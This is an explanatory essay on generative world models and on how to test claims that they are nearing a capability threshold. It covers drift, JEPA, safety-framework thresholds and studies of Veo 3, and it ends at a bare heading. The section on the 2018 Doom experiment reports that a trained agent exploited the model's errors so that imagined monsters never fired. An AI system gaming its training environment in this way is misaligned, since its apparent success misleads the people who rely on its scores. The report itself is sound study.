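# Forecasting capability thresholds in generative world models

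## How generative world models work

A generative world model is an AI system that produces video of an environment a little at a time and lets a user or another program act inside it. For example, a user can type a description of a snowy street, see a picture of it, and press a key to move forward, while the model generates new parts of the street as they come into view. The model has learned from recorded video what tends to happen next. It doesn't use a game engine or hand-written rules for gravity or for what lies behind a door.

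Developers want to use generative world models for games, film and robot training, and some expect the models to improve rapidly soon. In *Introducing Odyssey-2 Max*, Oliver Cameron (2026), a founder of the start-up Odyssey, likened his company's model to the language model GPT-2 "just before the transition to ChatGPT", a comparison many in the field have in mind. How well it holds depends partly on how these models work and on which of their faults more training could fix.

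The broader term *world model* covers any learned model that predicts how an environment changes, usually in response to actions. The predictions need not be images. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, explains the appeal in terms of imagination: an agent that can simulate the likely results of several actions can compare plans, or even practise, without acting in the real environment.

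### A small example from 2018

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which predates the survey of the same title, has considerably influenced current work. The system it describes is tiny by today's standards, so its parts are easy to see.

The first environment was a simple car-racing game. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of a program driving at random, saving each frame with its action. An encoder learned to compress each frame into 32 numbers, called a latent, from which a decoder could redraw a rough version of the picture. A second network, the predictor, learned to forecast the next latent. It estimates P(zₜ₊₁ | aₜ, zₜ, hₜ), the probability of each possible next latent z given the current latent, the action a, and h, a running memory of what has happened so far. It predicts a range of possible futures because in many environments the same action can lead to different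 results. Only the predictor has memory. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) classifies the design's encoder as memoryless, since it encodes each frame without reference to earlier ones.

The score was used only to train a small controller, which took the latent and the memory as inputs and chose the steering, acceleration and braking. The controller had 867 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, compared with 422,368 in the predictor and about 4.3 million in the encoder and decoder together. When the controller received only the current latent, the car wobbled and averaged 632 points. Adding the predictor's memory raised the average to 906, just above the average of 900 over 100 tries at which the game counts as solved. A fixed task with a fixed scoring rule, like this one, is called a benchmark.

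Training each network took less than an hour on one graphics chip. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. It is often measured in PF-days, where one PF-day is 10^15 operations a second for one day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 operations. If the chip performed 10^13 operations a second, a reasonable guess for 2018, an hour of training used roughly 0.0004 PF-days.

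The second experiment is closer to what companies now sell. In a version of the shooting game Doom, an agent has to dodge fireballs for as long as it can, and the task counts as solved if it survives for an average of 750 time steps, about 20 seconds. Here the predictor also learned to forecast whether the agent would die. Ha and Schmidhuber could then disconnect the real game and feed each predicted latent back in as the starting point for the next prediction. A sequence that a model generates from its own earlier outputs is called a rollout. They trained an agent entirely inside rollouts, and when they put it into the real game, it survived for about 1,100 steps on average.

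In early attempts, the agent exploited the model's mistakes by learning to move so that the imagined monsters never fired, which did not work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber addressed this by making the model's rollouts more random, through a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, the agent survived an average of 2,086 steps out of a possible 2,100 inside the model but 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than an agent pressing buttons at random. At 1.15, it averaged 918 steps inside the model and 1,092 in the real game. Across the five temperatures tested, the highest scores inside the model went with the lowest scores in the real game, which is a reason to be wary of any test that takes place only in a model's own output.

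### One step of a modern system

Systems in 2026 still use the encoder, predictor and decoder, but at a much larger scale. Runway, a company known for video generation, gives one of the fuller public accounts of such a system in *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026). Its model produces 720p video with sound at 24 frames a second.

A frame of 1,280 by 720 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, holds about 2.8 million numbers, and a second of video holds about 66 million. Predicting these one by one in real time would take a great deal of computation, so the model again works on latents. Suppose a user has opened a session in a desert and now presses the key for walking. The predictor is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and it has access to the opening description and the first frame throughout the session. It also receives the current input, which in Runway's demonstration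 is a camera movement and a preset phrase attached to the key, such as "The character moves forward". Finally, it has a sliding window of recent frames, in which each new frame replaces the oldest.

The predictor uses all this to compute latents for the next frame. The decoder turns them into a picture, and the new frame joins the window for the next step. Engineers call this process autoregressive because it uses its own outputs as inputs. At 24 frames a second, each cycle must finish in about 42 milliseconds. Once a session has begun, the encoder has little left to do, as in the imagined Doom, and before long the model has generated every frame in the window.

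The usual method for computing the latents is diffusion or the closely related flow matching. Training blends the latents of a real frame, x, with random noise, ε, as (1 − s)ε + sx, where s runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (all frame). In flow matching, the network receives the blend and estimates x − ε, the direction from the noise to the frame. In many versions of diffusion, it estimates the noise instead. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the squared error of these estimates. To generate a frame, the system starts from fresh noise, moves a short way in the estimated direction, makes a new estimate from there, and repeats until a clean frame remains. Different noise gives a different frame, so the system can generate one plausible future, whereas a network trained to give a single best guess would tend to blur several together.

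Validation loss is a model's average prediction error on data that developers hold back from training. Most studies of scale track it because it shows whether a model has learned something general or only memorised its training videos. But it measures single predictions, and a user of a world model experiences thousands in a row.

### Why a finished clip is easier

An ordinary text-to-video model also removes noise from latents, but it does so for the entire clip at once. *Coherent, Interactive Worlds*, a short report on Runway's previous generation of world models, contrasts this with the frame-by-frame method those models use. A whole-clip model is bidirectional, meaning that the end of the clip can influence the beginning. If a cup falls off a table in the eighth second, the model can adjust the third second so that the cup stands near the edge.

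Interaction makes this impossible because, as Cameron argues, the later frames would have to depend on actions that the user has not yet taken. An interactive model has to be causal, meaning that each frame may depend only on what came before, and the model cannot change a frame once it is on the screen. The two kinds of model also differ in speed. Odyssey's *We're pioneering world models, to go beyond language models*, a marketing page, compares ten-second clips that take minutes to generate with a stream that starts within 50 milliseconds.

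Interactive models are often built from clip models. Runway first trained its general audio-video model further on scenes with timed descriptions of every action. The resulting model followed instructions well but was still bidirectional and too slow, so a second round of training turned it into a causal model that can run indefinitely. Odyssey likewise trains its model to produce a clean picture in a few noise-removal steps instead of many. Progress in ordinary video generation can therefore carry over to world models, though not fully. Runway acknowledges that real-time generation still sacrifices fidelity for speed, and that sessions with all the actions written in advance look better than live ones because the text can describe far more of the scene than a key press does.

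### Drift

The model generates the first frame of a video from whatever the user supplied, and each later frame partly from the frames before it. By the 240th frame, ten seconds into a video at 24 frames a second, it is working from a history that consists almost entirely of its own predictions. Small errors feed into later frames and grow. This build-up, called drift, can make a face change, a wall move, or a parked car disappear.

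A model can be very good at predicting the next frame and still poor over a full minute, because small risks of error accumulate. If each new frame has a 1 in 100 chance of losing a detail, such as the colour of a car, the chance that the detail lasts ten seconds at 24 frames per second is 0.99^240, or about 9%. At a risk of 1 in 1,000, the chance is 79% over ten seconds but only 24% over a minute (1,440 frames). Real models are less simple than this. The predictor can copy the colour while the car is still in the window of recent frames, but a mistake also enters that window, and later frames may copy it. Some systems also produce several frames at each step, which leaves fewer steps at which the detail can be lost.

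Errors also grow because the model's inputs in use differ from those in training. A model trained only on real video learns to predict from undistorted footage. In a rollout, it predicts from its own slightly distorted output, so each prediction is likely to be slightly worse than the last. Cameron describes a final stage of training for Odyssey-2 Max that addresses this by preparing the model for long runs in which small errors at each step "would otherwise accumulate". He reports simulations of more than two minutes.

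Forgetting is a separate problem. GWM Worlds 2 loses access to frames once they leave its window. If a user walks past a red door and returns much later, the model can reproduce the door only if it appears in the opening description or the first frame. Otherwise, the model has to invent what stands there. A longer window helps but takes more time and memory at every step. More training could plausibly reduce the errors in each frame, but it cannot by itself recover information that the predictor no longer receives, so frame errors and forgetting may well improve at different rates.

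No developer claims to have eliminated drift. On the page for its newest world model, *Genie 4*, Google DeepMind warns that details and objects can shift over time. It says the problem is more noticeable in longer sessions, after several complex changes to the scene, and when the user moves around.

### Prediction without pictures

All of these systems can render what they predict. Yann LeCun thinks much of that work is wasted on details that nobody could predict. In 2022, while chief AI scientist at Meta, he proposed a rival design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which has encoders and a predictor but needs no decoder.

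In simplified form, a JEPA trains on video using two encoders and a predictor. One encoder receives part of a video, and the other receives the missing part, such as the next few moments. Each encoder turns its input into a list of numbers, called a representation. The predictor predicts the second representation from the first, and the loss is the distance between the prediction and the actual second representation. Because the model doesn't have to reconstruct the image, the encoders can discard details that are hard to predict, such as the exact flutter of leaves behind a moving car.

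If both encoders turned every video into the same list of numbers, a failure researchers call collapse, prediction would be perfect but the model would be useless. A common safeguard is to make the second encoder a slowly updated copy of the first, rather than adjusting it directly with the loss.

Generative world models and JEPAs both predict latents. Ha and Schmidhuber's predictor did so, and so do current video systems, although they are usually described as "predicting pixels". The difference is that a generative model's latents must keep enough information for a decoder to redraw the frame, while a JEPA's need not. To control a robot, a JEPA system can encode a picture of the goal, run various sequences of actions through the predictor, and choose the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. But it doesn't render a world that a player could see. Its loss is also hard to compare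 with another model's, because each model's error is measured in a space that model has learned. So a JEPA's success with robots would be little evidence that generative world models were about to improve, and vice versa.

### The leading systems at the end of 2026

Google DeepMind's Genie 4 adds sound and spoken dialogue to the visuals of Genie 3, which ran at 720p and 24 frames a second according to *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025). Users can also change the scene by typing while it runs. The company announced Genie 4 on 27 October and opened it to AI Ultra subscribers on 18 November, according to Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始 探索中の編集や環境音・会話の生成に対応* (2026). That article puts continuous use at about one minute, while Google DeepMind puts it at a few minutes. Runway introduced GWM Worlds 2 as a research preview on 3 September. Odyssey first showed Odyssey-3, the successor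 to the Odyssey-2 family, on 15 September and has since put a free demonstration online. Inc. Russia lists the model's training material as internet video with descriptions of events, recordings of play with the key presses, and physics simulations. Nvidia's Cosmos 3, from June, has a broader purpose. *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes a family of models that take in and produce text, images, video, sound and robot actions, so the same network can generate a scene or control a machine. Nvidia offers it as an open model for other developers to build on. Little public information is available for comparing the size of the commercial systems. Runway publishes neither the parameter count nor the training compute of GWM Worlds 2, and Cameron says only that Odyssey-2 Max has about three times the parameters of Odyssey-2 Pro and ten times the compute.

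## What a capability threshold can mean

Developers publish little about the size and training of their models, so outsiders have to judge much of the progress from the developers' own descriptions. Developers often describe world models as approaching a threshold. This can mean four things, and any one of them can be true while the other three are false.

| Claim | What it asserts | Graph | What would refute it |
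|---|---|---|---|
| Level threshold | A model's score on a fixed test will reach the standard that a given use requires | Score, with a horizontal line at the required level | The stated date passes with every model still below the line |
| Jump with scale | Over a small increase in model size, data or compute, the score rises far more than results from smaller models would suggest | Score against compute | Models of intermediate size fill the gap with steady gains |
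| Trend break | The yearly rate of improvement rises and stays higher | Score against time | The rate doesn't change, or soon falls back |
| Adoption event | Use or revenue rises rapidly, whether or not the models improve | Users or revenue against time | Use keeps growing at its old pace |

Phrases such as "far more" and "rapidly" need numbers before anyone can check the claim. For a jump with scale, a forecaster can plot the scores of smaller models against the logarithm of their training compute, fit a line, and read off b, the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute usually adds. The claim might then be that the next tenfold increase will add at least 3b. The choice of score matters a great deal, since some scores make steady progress look sudden. For a trend break, the forecaster compares the points gained per year before and after a chosen date, and has to say how long the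 higher rate must last. There is no trend break if scores leap once and then improve at the old rate, because the line has moved up but is no steeper.

Odyssey's results show how easy it is to confuse these claims. Cameron reports the models' physics scores on VBench 2, a benchmark for the faithfulness of generated video. Odyssey-2 scored 48.58 in October 2025, Odyssey-2 Pro scored 49.67 in January 2026, and Odyssey-2 Max scored 58.52 in April. Max took ten times as much training compute as Pro. Plotted against time, the score rises by about 1 point in the first three months and about 9 in the next three, which looks like a trend break, but no company can keep multiplying its compute by ten every three months.

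The scores are even less informative when plotted against compute, because Odyssey has published a compute ratio only for Pro and Max, and two points with nothing between them can't reveal a jump. Cameron claims that scale brought out behaviours that smaller models had not shown, but he illustrates this with clips, not with scores at several sizes. He also doesn't name a use that requires a physics score of 58, or of 70, so nobody can tell from these figures whether the models have crossed a level threshold.

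### Three cases

OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020 through a service for developers. It had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2, and could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in the prompt. Researchers and start-ups took notice, but most people never used it. Widespread public use began with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reported that ChatGPT had a million users within five days. Tran (2026), in *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models*, notes that people often date the current AI revolution to ChatGPT's release.

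The model behind ChatGPT followed instructions better than the original GPT-3, but developers had already been paying for broadly similar models for two years. ChatGPT made one available on a free web page where anyone could type a question. GPT-3 was mainly a gain in ability, while ChatGPT, which came 29 months later, was mainly an adoption event.

That gap matters for forecasts made by analogy. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, GPT-3 16 months later and ChatGPT 45 months later. *The GPT-2 Moment for World Models Is Here* (Cameron, 2026) places the equivalent moment for world models at 23 January 2026. If world models followed the same schedule, the counterpart of GPT-3 would appear in May 2027 and the counterpart of ChatGPT in late 2029, though there is no particular reason to expect that they will.

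A sudden rise in use doesn't require a sudden rise in ability. Suppose a maker of delivery robots tests every new version of its software on real streets. It will switch to simulated streets only when the simulated test gives the same result as the street test, safe or unsafe, in at least 95 cases out of 100. The results match in 80 cases in the simulator's first year and in five more each year after that. The company keeps testing on real streets for three years, then moves all its testing to the simulator in the fourth.

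Someone who followed the simulator's accuracy and knew the required level could have predicted the year of the switch, even though the jump in simulated tests looks like a breakthrough on its own. The switch is abrupt because there is one customer with one standard. If other companies needed 90 cases out of 100, or 99, they would switch in different years, and total use would grow more gradually.

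Use can also rise with no change in the model. In June 2026 Jeff Hawke, Odyssey's co-founder and chief technology officer, estimated that $30 a month would buy ten to fifteen hours of generated play, according to Air Street Press' *From driving the world to dreaming it*, an account of his talk published by an investor in Odyssey. If a games service with millions of subscribers added the same model at no extra charge, the number of users could multiply within weeks while the model's test results stayed the same. The extra revenue might pay for a better model later, but the growth in users alone would not show that the model had improved.

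### Thresholds in safety frameworks

In AI safety, a capability threshold usually means a level of ability at which a developer has promised to take precautions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a review of twelve companies' policies by a non-profit that tests AI systems, describes these as levels that would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. Nine of the twelve policies include them, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls such promises if-then commitments, meaning that if a model reaches the level, the developer must respond in a particular way.

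OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical needs them during development too. In cybersecurity, a model can reach High by automating entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI first placed a model at Critical on 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds an alert threshold to give early warning, because a model could otherwise reach a critical level between full assessments.

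Most of these are level thresholds, though developers set the level by the harm a model could do, not by its usefulness. Two of them resemble trend breaks. Google has a critical level for AI whose use has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate, but gives no figure for "substantially". OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement is more exact. It includes a case in which AI produces a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains this pace for several months. An outsider with access to the company's records could check whether this had happened.

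Developers sometimes announce that a model has crossed a capability threshold, or may have, without having measured a crossing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several developers said in 2025 that they could not rule out a crossing, and applied precautions on that basis. Such announcements partly reflect how cautious a company is, so they are a poor indicator of a model's ability.

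Neither Google nor OpenAI lists world models or simulation among its risk categories. Google's categories are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; and a group covering AI research and misalignment (AI that acts against its developers' intentions). OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and self-improvement, and studies five other areas, including long-range autonomy and nuclear threats. A world model would trigger safeguards only if it posed a risk in one of these areas, for instance by helping someone prepare an attack.

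The lists may change. Google says it keeps looking for new risk domains, and OpenAI told reporters in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI would add simulation to its tracked categories only if it met five criteria, including a plausible route to severe harm and a way to measure the ability. Tran describes one such route, in which a good enough general simulator could let a state develop advanced weapons with far less physical testing. She adds that nobody has yet comprehensively assessed what world models mean for national security. For now, world models could improve very quickly without triggering any of these commitments.

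### From a slogan to a question

A testable claim specifies an indicator, a baseline, a size of change, a date, and who will do the measuring. The claim "World models are in their GPT-2 era" specifies none of these, so anyone who wants to test it must first decide what it predicts.

People who use the GPT comparison don't all mean the same thing by it, although the obvious reading is that something like GPT-3 comes next. Air Street Press explains Hawke's "GPT-3 of world models" as the point at which the models start to generate real commercial demand, which would be an adoption event. Hawke cites the copywriting start-up Jasper as a business from the GPT-2 era, but it ran on GPT-3. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, Bill Peebles of OpenAI speaks of a "GPT-3.5 moment for video", which puts ordinary video generation at a later stage. Cameron's claim is closer to one about ability, since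 he expects larger scale to keep improving performance as it did for language models, and a forecast of it needs a score. A forecast of Hawke's version needs a question about customers or revenue, with a published figure for 2026 as its baseline.

One possible threshold is a set increase in the VBench 2 physics score from Odyssey-2 Max's baseline of 58.52. The size of the increase is harder to choose, because the three Odyssey models give only weak evidence of a trend. By the end of 2027, the score would reach about 66 at the rate of improvement between the first two models, but about 120 at the rate between the last two, which is above the scale's maximum of 100.

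Compute is a slightly better guide. The last tenfold increase added 8.85 points. At that rate, the 21.48 points from 58.52 to 80 would take about 2.4 more tenfold increases, or roughly 270 times the compute of Odyssey-2 Max. Reaching 80 by the end of 2027 would therefore probably take either a huge increase in training compute or much larger gains from each tenfold increase. This estimate is weak because it rests on only two models, but it shows that 80 is a demanding target.

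Odyssey measured its own models, so an independent group should run the test. That group should also retest Odyssey-2 Max, because a difference between two testers' methods could otherwise be mistaken for progress. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposed shared safety standards for language models, with capability limits based largely on perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and is the exponential of its average prediction error. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, and outsiders can't verify them. A threshold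 in a world model's validation loss would face the same difficulty, and comparison would be harder still because developers compress video in different ways.

With those choices made, the slogan becomes something like this:

> By 31 December 2027, will a generative world model that responds to actions in real time for at least two minutes score 80 or more on the physics part of VBench 2? A group independent of the model's developer must run the test, and the same test must give Odyssey-2 Max a score between 55 and 62.

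The question still needs a rule for what happens if no independent group runs the test. Voiding the question seems fairer than counting it as a "no", since a lack of testers is not evidence about the models. A "yes" would show a large gain on one measure. It would not show a jump with scale unless the developer also published scores for smaller models, nor would it show whether anyone found the simulations useful. A "no" would be evidence against rapid progress in simulated physics by the end of 2027, but not against an adoption event in 2029.

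### The objection from hindsight

A sceptic can reply that people recognise such moments only in hindsight. If language models had stopped improving in 2019, nobody would now speak of a GPT-2 era. Even Harvey, who thinks the comparison fits, says that when companies first opened language models to developers, "nobody predicted ChatGPT's meteoric rise" (*World Models Just Got Their GPT-2 Moment*, 2026).

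Forecasters have to choose what to measure as well as predict when it will happen. Someone writing a forecasting question in 2019 might well have chosen a reading-comprehension test. That test would not have captured GPT-3's ability to pick up tasks from a prompt, which made the model interesting, and it would have had nothing to do with a free chat page. A question about VBench 2 could turn out to be just as irrelevant to what matters about world models.

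But a question fixed in advance can still be scored. The question above will have an answer by early 2028, whatever people later call 2026, and anyone can then compare a forecaster who gave it a 70% chance with one who gave it 10%. Choosing the wrong indicator is a more serious risk. Forecasters can reduce it by asking several questions, for example about physics, memory, use in robot training and revenue, so that a change missing from one measure may show up in another. If supporters of the GPT-2 comparison rejected all such questions beforehand, it would be hard to say what they were predicting. Still, even a good set of questions could all resolve "no" while world models succeeded at something nobody had thought to ask about.

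## The argument that a threshold is near

A well-posed question can test a forecast of rapid progress, but it doesn't explain why anyone would make the forecast. Most people who expect a sudden rise in the abilities of world models reason from the history of language models. In steps, their argument runs like this:

1. Video models follow the same recipe as language models, in which a large network learns to predict a very large body of recorded data.
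2. In language, scaling up this recipe produced general abilities that nobody had trained for directly, and some of them arrived quickly.
3. Video models now show the first abilities of this kind.
4. The compute and data for training can keep growing.

So the abilities of generative world models will probably rise rapidly before long.

The conclusion follows from the four premises only if video responds to scale as text did and what clip models learn carries over to models that respond to actions. Suppose these two conditions together count as a fifth step. Someone who gives each step a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should put the whole argument at about 59% (0.9^5). At 80% a step, the figure is 33%. World models could still improve rapidly for some other reason, so neither figure is the probability that the conclusion is true.

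The word "rapidly" rests on premise 2. The other three premises would support steady improvement just as well.

### The case its supporters make

Cameron (2025), in *The Dawn of a World Simulator*, argues from the training objective. To predict the next word well, a language model has to learn grammar, meaning and the structure of long passages. By the same reasoning, a model that predicts the next frame well has to learn how things fall and how people behave. Cameron (2026), in *Why We Must Build World Models*, adds that video is better training data than text, because language is "a thin, biased slice of reality" that contains only what people chose to write down. On whether scale will work again, Cameron wrote when announcing the GPT-2 moment that "we see no reason this won't hold true for world models".

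Hawke also draws on the history of self-driving cars. He was a founding engineer at Wayve, which trained cars to drive from data alone when that was an unpopular idea. According to Air Street Press, he concluded from this that simple models trained purely on data "almost always" win, and that narrow models rarely stay ahead of general ones for long. He couldn't name a specialised legal model that had kept its lead, because Anthropic's general language model "just got better". At Odyssey, going from one billion to fifteen billion parameters raised benchmark scores. Yet Hawke placed the field in "the GPT-2 era", with promising output and a few early commercial experiments, but mass adoption still ahead.

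In heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*, Jack Parker-Holder, who co-led Genie 3 at Google DeepMind, calls Genie "more of a language model than a classic video model" because it generates each frame from what came before. In an interview for a16z speedrun's *Inside Google DeepMind's Quest to Build Infinite Digital Worlds*, he traces the project to 2022, when his team wanted more varied environments for training agents. Language and image models were improving, and the team guessed that video would be next, then interactive video.

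One obstacle was that ordinary video, unlike text, does not supply its own training targets, because it has no record of which button anyone pressed. Genie 1 inferred a set of actions from the changes between frames, so it could learn from unlabelled footage. Genie 2 was, in Parker-Holder's words, "a bet that autoregressive generation could scale". From a single picture it could simulate smoke, mirrors, gravity and water, which he describes as emergent knowledge, though its worlds typically degraded after 20 seconds. Genie 3 stayed consistent for a few minutes, according to Parker-Holder and Fruchter. Google DeepMind gives about the same duration for Genie 4, so there is no sign yet of a second increase that large, although the company may be limiting sessions to save computation.

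### What Veo 3 could do

The fullest evidence for premise 3 concerns Veo 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates finished video clips and doesn't respond to actions. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) asked whether it could do tasks zero-shot, meaning from a prompt alone, without training on those tasks.

In each trial, the group gave Veo a picture to use as the first frame and a written instruction, and Veo generated an eight-second video. To test whether Veo could find the edges in a photograph, for example, they asked for the outlines to turn black while everything else faded away. Of the 18,384 videos they generated, 744 were for a survey of 62 tasks, with 12 attempts at each, and the rest were for seven tasks that they scored more carefully.

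The survey starts with visual perception, then covers physics, image editing and puzzles. Veo 3 sharpened a blurred picture and rolled a mirrored ball through a room with plausible reflections in all 12 attempts at each task. It completed a small Sudoku in 8 of 12 attempts, moved a mouse through a maze to its cheese in 2, and popped numbered bubbles in the right order in 1.

Wiedemer and colleagues judged the videos themselves and took any success rate above zero as a sign that the model has the ability, which is a generous standard. When asked to get a walnut out of an aquarium, Veo 3 showed someone fetching it with a tool in 11 of 12 videos, but something passed through the glass in all but one of them. The paper separately lists tasks the model failed, such as tying a knot or folding a T-shirt, so the 62 tasks are not a fair sample of what a person might ask for.

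Four of the seven scored tasks have clear figures:

| Task | Veo 3, best of ten attempts | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Outline the edges in 50 photographs | 0.77 out of 1 | 0.90 for the best specialised model |
| Colour in each object in 50 easy photographs | 0.74 out of 1 | 0.73 for Nano Banana, Google's image editor |
| Line up the one to nine animals in a picture | Up to 93% with the right number | Veo 2 did about as well as guessing |
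| Solve 5 × 5 mazes | 78% | 14% for Veo 2 |

Counting the best of ten attempts raises scores considerably. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solved every maze 14% of the time would therefore score 78% over ten attempts. Because some mazes are easier than others, the average for a single attempt could be higher, and a score of 78% is consistent with any average from 14% to 78%. In the animal task, someone who guesses a number from one to nine is right 11% of the time on one try but has a 69% chance of being right at least once in ten, which makes a score of 93% much less impressive.

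This way of scoring is fair for some uses but not others. A film editor can generate ten clips and keep one, but a player in a live world sees only a single rollout. A robot maker can't pick the best of ten predictions without already knowing what will happen.

Wiedemer and colleagues found no sign that the gains were levelling off by the tenth attempt, and they expect methods that use more computation per answer to help. Extra attempts can correct random errors, but they don't help when the model makes the same mistake every time. In a set of visual analogies, Veo 3 had to change one object in the same way that another had changed. It could copy changes of colour or size, but on reflections and rotations it scored below the 33% expected from guessing, and a majority vote over several attempts lowered its score, because it tended to turn the object about the wrong axis.

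The wording of the prompt mattered too. Wiedemer and colleagues tried ten ways of asking Veo 3 to complete a symmetrical pattern, and its success rate on random patterns ranged from 4% to 68%. They infer that their results are a lower bound on the model's ability, since a better prompt might always exist. But they chose their prompts carefully, so an ordinary user would probably get worse results.

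A language model may also account for some of the results. Google's service uses one to rewrite each prompt before the video model receives it, and the group suspects that this rewriter solved the Sudoku. To test whether a language model could also have solved the maze, symmetry and robot navigation tasks, the group gave the pictures to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, which couldn't reliably solve them alone.

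Scores on mazes rose from 14% to 78% between Veo 2 and Veo 3, which came out within about half a year of each other. Wiedemer and colleagues see this as evidence of rapid progress and think it "conceivable" that vision will have its own GPT-3 moment. They add that GPT-3 also did worse than specialised models on many tasks. But they don't give the size or training compute of either Veo model, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from scale and how much from better data or a new design.

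"Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners" suggests that a video model can reason through a "chain of frames", much as a language model reasons by writing out its steps. The analogy is loose for clip models because they are bidirectional, so earlier frames can depend on later ones, while a language model writes its steps in order. A causal, interactive model would fit the analogy better, though it couldn't go back and correct a mistake in an earlier frame.

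### A more doubtful test

A month later, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the same claim in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* and judged video models "not yet reliable" as standalone reasoners. Their benchmark, MME-CoF, has 59 prompts in 12 categories, including physics, rotation, counting, charts and medical images. Six models each made six videos for every prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded each video from 0 to 4 on five criteria, and the final score is the average across all the videos rather than the score of the best one.

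No model averaged as much as 2. OpenAI's Sora 2 came first with 1.72, the main version of Veo 3 scored 1.45, and Kling v1, an older model from the Chinese company Kuaishou, scored 0.64. Kling's videos were the most visually stable, scoring 2.43, but they almost never did what the prompt asked, scoring 0.01 for following instructions. Sora 2 had the best score for following instructions, at only 0.59.

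Guo and colleagues also examined Veo 3's videos one by one. The model could trace a short path with few branches, but on long routes it took wrong turns and didn't follow an overall plan. In one robot task, it generated a new cucumber instead of moving the one in the picture. It drew reflections convincingly, as in the Veo 3 study, but parts that should have turned together did not. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model reproduces familiar patterns rather than applying principles.

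Their benchmark has its own faults. No category has more than seven prompts. Scores vary so much between videos (a standard deviation of about 1.5 on a four-point scale) that the order of the leading models means little. A language model did the scoring, although *V-ReasonBench* (2025), another benchmark for the same purpose, cautions that such models are not always reliable as the only judge.

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiedemer and colleagues mostly ask whether Veo 3 can ever do a task, while Guo and colleagues ask how well it usually does. A model that solves a maze once in six tries has the ability by the first standard and is close to useless by the second. Premise 3 is only about "first abilities", which can be unreliable, as GPT-2's were, so neither study refutes it.

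Tests of the models that followed show the same pattern. On *V-ReasonBench*, six models, including Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3.1, had clear strengths and limits. *Beyond the Last Frame* (2025) reports that Veo 3.1 reached the right final frame in 66% of cases and Sora 2 in 70%, but both fell below 30% when the whole video had to be right. In 36% of cases for Veo 3.1 and 46% for Sora 2, the model reached a correct ending through a faulty process. Such faults matter in a world model because a player or robot has to go through every frame, though they may not matter to someone who wants only the answer to a puzzle.

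*Thinking with Video* (2025) offers the argument more support. It found that video models did better when the prompt included a few worked examples, the ability that made GPT-3 stand out. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) calls the Veo 3 results "early evidence", which would describe all of this work. Every model in these studies dates from 2025 or earlier and makes finished clips. For interactive models, premise 3 depends on benchmarks of physics, memory and control in live sessions.

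### Words and pixels

LeCun's view that generative models waste effort on unpredictable details counts against premise 1, because text contains far fewer such details than video does. Writers have already done much of the abstraction. The sentence "the car turned left" leaves out the road's texture and shadows, which a video of the turn would record.

The number of possible outcomes differs too. GPT-2 chose each token, a word or part of a word, from a list of about 50,000, so it could give every option a probability. A 720p frame has 2.8 million colour values, each with 256 levels. The number of possible frames is therefore more than six million digits long, and no network can list them all.

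The training loss makes the problem worse. Suppose a ball rolls across a lawn and covers 1% of the frame. If the loss counts every part of the frame equally, 99% of its weight falls on grass and sky. A larger model could cut its error substantially by drawing better grass, without learning anything more about how balls roll. Its validation loss would fall smoothly, as it does for language models, but the abilities people care about might not improve with it.

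Supporters reply that modern systems predict latents, which have already lost some fine detail, and can generate one plausible future without listing all the others. They add that text also contains plenty of noise, such as arbitrary names and spelling mistakes, and language models learned from it anyway. Some visual detail is also informative. To draw the reflections in a rolling mirrored ball, a model has to keep track of the surrounding room, and Veo 3 managed this every time.

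These replies make it hard to maintain that the recipe can't work for video, but they don't show that it works efficiently. If using 100 times as much compute mostly improves how grass looks, premise 1 could be true and the conclusion false. Researchers can measure how much ability each increase in compute adds, and LeCun's objection is best read as a prediction that the gains will be disappointing.

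One of Cameron's examples partly supports LeCun's position. Cameron argues that general world models appear within reach because self-driving companies largely solved prediction from video for a single domain years ago. But the systems he describes start from a representation of the road and predict where the drivers and pedestrians will be, without having to render the scene. This is closer to LeCun's proposal than to Odyssey's product.

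The two men agree that language is not enough but differ over what a model should predict instead. *Why the AI field's biggest names are betting billions on 'world models'* (Goldman, 2026) quotes a lecture in which LeCun calls language systems "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world".

### One history

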